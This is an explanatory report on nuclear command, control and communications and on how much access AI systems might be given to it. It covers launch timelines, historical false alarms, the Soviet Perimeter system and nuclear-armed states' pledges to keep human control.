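# AI access to nuclear command and control, and the use of AI to defend nuclear systems

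## How nuclear command works and what AI access to it could mean

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons by a head of state or other authorised leaders. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, networks, command centres, procedures and people through which they exercise it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each needs both. The American system has used computers since the 1950s for tasks such as sorting radar signals, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now being considered for much more of the work. Any discussion of whether AI should have "access to nuclear command" needs to specify which parts of the system are meant, because there are hundreds and very few of them can launch a weapon.

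Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The president's right to order a strike belongs to NC2, while satellites, radios and undersea cables belong to NC3. People often use "NC3" for both. This usually does little harm, but the distinction matters for software, because a program can help run an undersea cable without affecting the president's authority to order a strike.

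*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists more than 250 components in the American system, including warning satellites and radars, fixed and airborne command posts, land lines, radios, and the terminals that receive messages aboard submarines and bombers. The armed services added these over decades, and nobody designed the system as a whole. Its boundary is also unclear because, as Shanahan points out, a great many ordinary military networks feed into NC3 or could.

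The US Defense Department listed five essential functions of the system in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of nuclear policy:

- detection, warning and attack characterisation, which means noticing a launch and working out what is coming and where it will land;
- adaptive nuclear planning, or building new strike options during a crisis when the prepared ones do not fit;
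- decision-making conferencing, which puts the president in touch with commanders and advisers;
- receiving and executing presidential orders;
- enabling the management and direction of forces, so that crews and weapons are ready and commanders can keep directing them.

Strictly, the department called these functions of command and control. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of AI and the modernisation of the American system, lists the same five as functions of NC3, so even specialists use the two terms loosely. An older Pentagon list, which Cortino and Murphy still use, has situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. It covers nearly the same activities, but it treats missile warning, one of the areas where AI could matter most, as part of monitoring world events generally.

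### The always/never rule

A nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and that nobody can ever use them otherwise. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine nuclear-armed states, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. American officials also call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control.

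The two halves conflict. A lock that would stop a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one whose codes fail to arrive during a war. Militaries manage this mostly by dividing control among people and codes. Under a two-person rule, a step such as turning a launch key requires two people acting together, or two parts of one code. Separate codes also serve different purposes. An authenticating code proves that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead.

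The authority to launch nuclear weapons is therefore separate from the ability to launch them, a distinction Lewis and Tertrais consider fairly important. An American president has the authority to order a launch but cannot physically launch anything. A missile crew has the hardware but lacks both the authority and the unlocking codes until an order arrives.

States strike this balance differently, and the same state may shift over time. A state that fears decapitation, an attack meant to kill its leaders or cut their links to the forces, has reason to favor "always". It might authorize commanders in advance to fire in stated circumstances (predelegation), accepting a somewhat higher risk that someone fires without a proper order.

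### Who may give the order

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this policy of sole presidential authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper and reports that the Defense Department restated it in 2024. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress, says the president needs nobody's concurrence and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

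Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Knight-Boyle adds that only senior officers at the command centre and the head of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, would know enough to object. A crew in an underground bunker cannot tell why an order came. The defence secretary's role is also unclear. Lewis and Tertrais cite a Pentagon official who in 2017 placed the secretary in the chain of command for a launch order, and a former secretary, William Perry, who said the order can bypass the secretary.

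Outsiders know less about the other nuclear-armed states. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) find that Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, whose heads of government are prime ministers, lean towards collective decisions. They put France and Russia closest to the American model. They describe China's practice as more collective but doubt that this still holds under Xi Jinping. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* (2017) gives a different account of Russia, in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes and probably all three would have to approve a strike. According to the same source, the leaders of France and North Korea can order a strike alone. Whatever the legal arrangement, a chain of people has to act before an order takes effect, and Lewis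 and Tertrais say this is true even of Perimeter, Russia's partly automated back-up system.

### From detection to launch

The demand for speed comes largely from the risk that an attack could destroy American land-based missiles in their fixed silos. A long-range missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes. The United States has the option to launch on warning, which means firing its land-based missiles after sensors detect the attack and before the warheads land, but no standing rule requires it. Hays notes that the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions, or ride out the whole attack before responding.

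The best-known public schedule for this case is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). Its times are unofficial estimates. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before becoming an outside expert on nuclear command.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear missile threat to North America |
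| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity |
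| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command centre writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, set targets, unlock missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin launching |

Detection uses both satellites and radars because they work on different physical principles, so a single cause is unlikely to fool both. This matters because the system has produced false warnings. But the radars do not detect a missile until about ten minutes into its flight. By then the president may already be hearing about options, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this pressure might order a launch before the radar data arrives.

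The conference has two stages. Officers and advisers first hold an emergency conference to work out what is happening, and more senior people join as the evidence gets stronger. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, described this to Knight-Boyle as a graduated process that works from the bottom up, though in a massive surprise attack the duty officers would bring in the president at once. When the president wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference, which the Pentagon's command centre runs.

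A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The book was a heavy set of war plans until Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could use it in a hurry. A president who likes none of the options can ask Strategic Command for a new one. Planners can prepare a small strike fairly quickly, but they would not have time to prepare one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives, partly because lawyers review new plans even in a crisis.

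The president next reads a code from a card, called the "biscuit", to confirm their identity to the command centre. The card does not unlock any weapons, contrary to the popular idea of presidential "nuclear codes". The command centre then turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authenticating codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step takes as little as one minute, while Blair estimates two.

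Launch crews take cards from locked safes and compare the codes on them with those in the message. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and the crews "vote" to launch by turning their keys at the set time. Two votes are enough, so the launch would go ahead even if three crews refused. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, and the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrives. Nobody can recall or disarm any of these missiles after launch.

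Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. The table allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it under ten, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three at best after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. Blair's schedule leaves no room for delay, since the last silo missile leaves in the same minute that the first Russian warhead may land. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about half that time, roughly 15 minutes, when the president would still be deliberating on Blair's schedule.

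But the pressure applies mainly to the missiles in silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could fire much later, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. A president who is willing to lose the land-based missiles has much longer to decide.

### The AI terms

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. For example, engineers might train a program on thousands of infrared images until it can tell missile exhaust from sunlight on clouds. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text. It can answer questions, summarise reports and write computer code.

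An AI agent pursues a task over many steps with some independence, by running programs, sending messages or changing files. Many current agents are built around a language model. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run as an agent, depending on what its operators connect it to.

Here, an aligned AI is one that reliably pursues what its legitimate operators intend, including when nobody is watching and when the situation is new. The definition covers what the system is trying to do, not how competent it is, so an aligned AI could still mistake a reflection for a missile.

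### What access consists of

Access has three parts: what a system can read, what it can change, and whether a person must approve before a change takes effect. Two systems built on the same model can differ on all three.

Read-only access ranges from an old equipment manual to the live satellite feed. Even if an AI can't act on what it reads, this access can be harmful, because a program that can read the war plans gives a spy one more place to steal them from.

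A program's permissions determine what it can change. If it can read a network's activity log but cannot write to any machine, it cannot shut a machine down, however badly it malfunctions. This matters more with agents than with older software. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on advanced AI agents will be far harder than directing them towards a task. If that is right, withholding a permission is a much better safeguard than telling an agent not to do something.

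Approval comes in two common forms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself and a person can stop it. How useful the second arrangement is depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. An engineer can reconnect a computer that a program has wrongly cut off, but nobody can recall a missile in flight. Human approval also depends on how much time and information the person has. In Blair's schedule, the president has one minute to be briefed on both the threat and the options, and an AI's advice would have to fit inside that minute.

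### Six levels of access

The following scale organizes the rest of the discussion. It does not come from any government's doctrine, and its examples are illustrations, not reports of systems in use.

| Level | What the AI may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on offline copies | Search a copy of a radio terminal's software for security flaws, on a computer with no link to the live network |
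| 2 | Monitor live systems and alert people | Read a command post's network logs and tell an analyst about a suspicious login |
| 3 | Advise on warnings or options | Combine satellite and radar data and estimate whether an object is a missile or space debris |
| 4 | Change live supporting systems | Cut an infected server off from a communications network |
| 5 | Transmit or execute orders | Turn the president's decision into a launch message and send it to the crews |
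| 6 | Decide on launch | Choose to fire, with no decision by a president or other authorised leader |

The scale ranks AI systems mostly by what they can affect, so whether they need human approval has to be stated separately. A level 4 program that proposes cutting off the server and waits for an engineer has much less power than one that cuts it off at once while an engineer watches. A system also doesn't need the access described at every lower level. For example, a program that only passes on launch messages doesn't need satellite data.

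Level 6 is the most dangerous because it removes the human decision, but the order of the lower levels is not a reliable guide to danger. A level 4 program that restarts a spare server at the wrong moment may take up only ten minutes of an engineer's time. A level 3 program that mistakes a reflection for a missile could do more harm if the warning team, under pressure, accepts the result. The program has changed nothing, but the team's report may go from "no" to "medium" confidence, and at medium confidence officers notify the president. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

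Level 4 can also fail seriously, mostly on the "always" side of the always/never rule. A program that isolates the wrong link could leave a submarine unable to receive a genuine order, and an enemy who learned how to provoke that mistake could block orders without breaking into anything else.

At level 5, a program that writes the message and draws on valid codes could do far more damage than a relay that only carries a finished message, because a relay without access to the codes would struggle to forge an order that crews would accept. People have already made mistakes at this step. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

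Even level 1 carries some risk, although the AI never touches a live system. An AI that spends a month studying an offline copy of message-handling software may produce a very good list of the software's flaws. The people who maintain the software need that list, but it would also help anyone planning an attack, so it needs guarding almost as closely as the live system.

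## What militaries automated, and what they kept for people, since the 1950s

Armed forces automated the detection of attacks long before they considered automating decisions about how to respond. In the early 1950s the United States began work on the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers for air defence. The radars sent their readings over telephone lines to large computers, which combined them into tracks of individual aircraft and displayed the tracks on screens. Officers decided which aircraft were hostile and which interceptors to send. The computers could then work out a course for the interceptor and radio steering commands to it.

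Missiles soon made much of this obsolete. The last part of the basic SAGE system opened in December 1961, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon in 1975 by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. By then planners were working out how to run air defence after an attack had destroyed SAGE. Interceptors could not stop a ballistic missile, so warning now served mainly to get bombers off the ground and give leaders time to decide.

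The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) used large radars in Greenland, Alaska and Britain to cover the northern approaches to North America. They could detect a missile about 3,000 miles away, which gave roughly 15 minutes' warning and estimates of how many warheads were coming and where and when they would land. In the early 1960s Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, kept half its bombers ready to take off within those 15 minutes. SAC could launch bombers on an uncertain warning because it could call them back, which it could not do with missiles.

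Infrared satellites took longer, and the first operational satellite of the Defense Support Program went into orbit in 1971, after more than a decade of experiments. It could detect the heat of a launch within minutes, which increased the warning of a missile coming over the pole to perhaps 27 minutes. Wainstein and colleagues think that officials wanted the better information even more than the extra time. In exercises with the earlier sensors, leaders had to decide whether and how to retaliate knowing little more than that some number of warheads was on the way.

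### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The United States developed these locks largely because it feared that an allied government, a rogue officer or an invading army might use one of the American weapons stationed abroad. By 1960 many of these weapons were in allied countries, some partly under the control of local forces. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

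The services resisted the locks because commanders disliked losing their independence and feared that a jammed lock or a missing code would leave them with useless warheads in a war. Adoption took decades. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, found that some short-range weapons still had no locks, and the navy did not finish fitting its weapons until the 1990s.

Blair, the former launch officer, claimed that SAC got around the problem on its Minuteman missiles by setting the codes to eight zeros, and that launch checklists required crews to confirm the zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Both statements could be true, since the Air Force has never fired a Minuteman in war and its denial may not cover how the codes were set.

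The lock requires no judgement because it only compares the digits someone enters with the correct ones. Later versions also shut down after several wrong tries. The lock can block a launch but cannot start one, so it does not increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

### How often the warning system was wrong

Warning computers were riskier, because a wrong output could push people towards a launch. Warning satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every missile, so they also picked up other sources of heat. The best public figures come from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 147, or about two a week, to assess detections that might have been a threat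 to North America.

Only four of these led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president.

Two of the four began with real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the West Coast picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call at 4 a.m. He wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) that the radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired practice missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*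 (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers knew that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka.

The other two came from faults in the computer system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning command.

### The moon, October 1960

The BMEWS radar at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system classed them as a possible missile attack. The equipment was working properly, but its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon.

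Wainstein and colleagues give the least dramatic account, in which the system predicted no impact points and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later added better filtering so that the moon could not trigger the alarm again.

Popular accounts are more dramatic and disagree with one another. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that NORAD received warning of a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and adds that some sources describe a calm check while others describe panic. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* (Gulf News) describes dozens of missiles. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* (Today I Found Out) describes nearly 1,000, and says NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, had the authority to order a strike on the Soviet Union. That authority is very doubtful, since NORAD ran warning and air defence and did not command the bombers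 and missiles needed for a strike.

How long it took is also uncertain. A 1973 book quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland* puts it at twenty minutes, but the same passage says crews were fuelling missiles and calls the radar "White Alice", so it is weak evidence. Wainstein and colleagues give no duration.

NORAD had little to check the radar against, because no other BMEWS site was operating yet and the infrared satellites were eleven years away. But it knew from the news that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack that day seem unlikely.

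### Test data, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. It looked convincing because it came from software that simulated such an attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter.

According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. Some warning sensors sent data directly to them, bypassing NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars showed no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 in flight. The officers concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack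 was under way, possibly because it counts from a different moment.

Meanwhile ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown's account is probably better on this point because, although he had an interest in reassuring the president, he was writing within two weeks and had the military's records.

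NORAD was running the simulation to test its computers, and the data somehow crossed into the live warning display, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. The usual story is that a technician loaded a training tape, but the cause is less certain than that, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, which cost $16 million.

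The most famous story about this alarm is second-hand. Robert Gates, a former White House staff member and later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The hour and the rising count also fit the alarm of June 1980, so Gates or Brzezinski may have combined the two alarms. The number of missiles on the screens is also unclear from other sources, since the National Security Archive has given a figure of 1,400 as well.

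The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about it at the time.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC's headquarters showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), describes how the count grew. At SAC it jumped to 200, then reached 2,020 six minutes after the first display, with the BMEWS radars supposedly detecting the missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screens, which had been clear, showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

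SAC phoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, stayed normal throughout. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were all seeing different figures. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, but the Pentagon's conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

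By then SAC's bomber crews had started their engines, and an airborne command post had taken off in the Pacific. SAC's duty officer had little to decide, because standing instructions were to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. The officer was in the loop but applied a fixed rule, much as a program would. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before acting.

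Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's test messages. NORAD sent these messages continuously to the other command posts to check its lines. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending.

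A smaller version of the fault had appeared for six seconds on 28 May. After 3 June, engineers installed a software check to catch it, but on 6 June the false missiles appeared again and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Hart and Goldwater describe the 6 June alert as a successful attempt to reproduce the error, since NORAD had deliberately returned its computers to the same configuration. But according to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that the suspected chip would not fail again in tests, though it is still the most likely cause.

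Officials disagreed about how serious the false warnings were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, states that the false warnings nearly caused an international crisis. Brown assured Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step, but called the situation very serious and said his confidence in the computers had weakened further.

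Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Officers had handled the stray data well, but there was some confusion afterwards, and Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have coped with a real attack that arrived just after the stray data. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to leave and put their own forces on alert. An American defence official could not rule this out.

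### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre outside Moscow, and most of what is publicly known about that night comes from his later interviews.

The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov's staff checked the satellite's images and could not see a missile, but this did not rule one out. Ground radars would have picked up real missiles only about a quarter of an hour after launch, and Petrov did not wait for them. Within a few minutes, usually given as about five, he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system,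 which had only recently entered service. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. The radars never detected anything, and investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of a launch.

Accounts differ on how close this came to war. Petrov's job was to tell others whether the warning was credible, and he could not launch missiles himself. Many writers assume that his superiors would have prepared to fire if he had confirmed the warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that no decision to launch could have rested on a single source of warning. If Soviet commanders followed that rule, the missing radar data would have stopped them whatever Petrov said. But the alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were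 very poor, and nobody can be sure that leaders with a few minutes to act would have waited for a second source.

### Perimeter

At about the same time, the Soviet Union was testing Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which automated steps closer to the launch itself. Soviet leaders feared that accurate American submarine missiles could kill them before they could order retaliation, and Perimeter was meant to ensure that the order would still go out. It entered service in January 1985.

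Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped to develop the system, described how it worked:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. Sensors that measure ground shocks, radiation and air pressure look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they find one, the system checks its communication links to the war room of the General Staff. If the links work and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order a counterattack is still alive.
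4. If the links are dead, the system transfers launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The officers can then fire command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

The fourth step is disputed. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically if its sensors detected an attack, even if all the leaders were dead. The same year another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a Soviet missile institute, agreed that the military had dropped the automatic design, and said it had done so on Korobushin's own advice.

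These accounts are consistent if the Soviet Union designed two systems, an automatic one that it never built and a semi-automatic one that it did. Most later accounts support this. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in the bunker who would have to decide whether to launch, and the researcher Pavel Podvig also says that the system requires human action. But the Russian government has not released the records that would settle the question.

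It is also unclear how much the officers would really decide. They would be underground and cut off from their commanders, and they would have just received the system's report that nuclear weapons had hit their country and the General Staff was gone. They could refuse, but they would have almost nothing to check the report against.

The third condition is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because communication links can fail for ordinary reasons. In November 1961, SAC lost its lines to NORAD and to the warning radars at the same moment and alerted all its bomber bases in the United States. A B-52 flying near Thule reached the radar station by radio and confirmed that there had been no attack. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Perimeter would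 not have acted on lost communications alone, because it also required signs of an explosion.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against haste. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died. His argument is reasonable, because the system would have relieved some of the pressure to launch on warning that made the 1983 alarm so dangerous. But it would have done so only if leaders trusted it, and it meant relying on its sensors and a few junior officers.

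### Other answers to decapitation

The United States and Britain faced the same problem and relied less on machines.

| Arrangement | What leaders prepare in advance | Who decides if the leaders are dead | What machines do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US predelegation | Written authority for stated circumstances | Senior military commanders | Carry the commanders' orders |
| US emergency rocket communications system | Rockets with radio transmitters | Whoever still has the authority to give an order | Broadcast the order |
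| British letters of last resort | A sealed letter aboard each missile submarine | The submarine's commander, following the letter | Launch the missiles on the crew's command |
| Soviet Perimeter | A decision to switch the system on | Duty officers in a bunker, by most accounts | Detect explosions, test links, pass on authority and broadcast orders |

In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved predelegation, which allowed senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if an attack left no time to reach the president or had cut the president off. Later administrations kept versions of these instructions, which stayed secret for decades. Predelegation increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war, but it left the decision with officers who could weigh what they knew.

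The emergency rocket communications system, in service from the 1960s until 1991, was the closest American equivalent of Perimeter's hardware. A crew recorded a launch order in a transmitter on top of a missile, and the missile would broadcast it from high above the earth to any forces in range. It had no sensors that could trigger it. The American Bomb Alarm System used optical detectors to locate nuclear blasts and show commanders the pattern of an attack, but it did not trigger any weapons. The United States therefore had working versions of most of Perimeter's parts by the late 1960s but never connected them in the same way.

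British prime ministers write letters of last resort by hand soon after taking office. The letters tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government, and the navy destroys them unopened when the prime minister leaves. The choices are said to include retaliating, holding back, joining an ally's forces or leaving the matter to the commander. Before opening the safe, the commander has to establish that Britain has been destroyed, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Perimeter uses dead communication links to reach much the same conclusion, but the commander is a person on a hidden submarine who can take weeks to decide if necessary. A state with vulnerable forces and leaders a few minutes from an enemy's missiles may feel unable to wait that long.

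### What the cases support

Militaries automated detection, calculation and the carrying of messages early, and they accepted locks that could only block a weapon's use. None is known to have let a machine decide on launch, unless the minority account of Perimeter is right. Between these extremes, what they automated depended largely on whether the action could be undone. SAC started bomber engines under a nearly automatic rule because it could switch them off again. Perimeter was unusual in bringing machines much closer to an irreversible action, and the Soviet Union built it because it feared nobody would be left to retaliate.

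Officers and leaders may have shown this restraint because they objected in principle to letting a machine decide, or because the machines of the time were too unreliable to trust. If unreliability was the reason, better machines would weaken the objection. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the American evidence, because the computers kept failing. The Soviet decision to drop the automatic design is stronger evidence of an objection in principle, because engineers could have built it. But Danilevich called such triggers dangerous, and a fear of malfunction would explain that equally well.

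People also deserve somewhat less credit for ending the false alarms than they usually get. In 1979 and 1980 they compared NORAD's output with data from satellites and radars that had detected nothing, and a simple program could have done the same. One of NORAD's repairs in 1980 was a program that checked that each outgoing message matched the data put in. The alarms of 1960 and 1983 are better evidence for human judgement, because the sensors had detected something and there was little or nothing to compare it with in time. Knowledge from outside the system therefore counted for more. In 1960 Khrushchev was in New York, which made a Soviet attack unlikely, and in 1983 Petrov reasoned that a war was unlikely to start with only five missiles. His reasoning could have misled him in a real attack, though, since an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

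All four alarms ended well, but that is weak evidence that the system was safe. If each had carried the same independent chance of disaster, four good outcomes would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a chance as high as 53 per cent each time. The true figure was surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the safeguards rather than the outcomes. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false alarm had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no archive left, so historians would find a record of good outcomes whether the system was safe or lucky.

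Secrecy also limits the record. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012. Before June 1980 NORAD did not count how often equipment failures produced false data, though its spokesmen guessed it happened two or three times a year. Officials also had reasons to play incidents down, and Brown advised Carter to be honest internally but to fix the system with as little publicity as possible. Most of the Soviet evidence comes from the memories of a few retired officers, who contradict one another. Almost nothing comparable is public about false alarms in China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, so any pattern here is drawn mostly from American cases, with a Soviet exception.

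## What the rules on human control of nuclear weapons require

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a collection of these statements, includes none from Israel or North Korea. The seven promises are worded differently, which affects how much AI each government could use without breaking its own. China and India mainly promise that people will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France also promise human involvement in the steps that inform the decision and carry it out, a promise that could cover most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

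### In, on and out of the loop

A person in the loop has to approve an action, a person on the loop can only stop it, and a person out of the loop has no part in it. Under the definition of "in the loop" that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, an operator must select a weapon's specific targets and authorise the attack on them.

This definition suits a missile but is hard to apply to warning or planning. A program that sorts satellite data doesn't attack targets, so it is unclear what a person would have to approve. An officer might check every detection, check only those the program passes on, or approve the program once and let it run for years. A government could describe all three as having a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association says there are no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not holding talks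 on how to put the principle into practice.

### What each state has promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper submitted to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Two months later, in its Nuclear Posture Review, the United States made the same promise about the president's decisions but replaced "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". The new wording was arguably stricter, because someone can be involved by only watching a screen without being in the loop.

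In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the narrowest promise, affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It did not cover warning, planning or the transmission of orders.

| State | Main statements | Key words | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022, 2024, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information, decision and execution |
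| Britain | 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Information, decision and execution |
| France | 2022, noted again in 2026 | The same joint wording as Britain | Information, decision and execution |
| Pakistan | 2024 and a later UN submission | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, and more under a 2024 document it endorsed |
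| India | February and October 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| China | 2024, 2025 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision to use |
| Russia | 2024, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed | None | Nothing promised |

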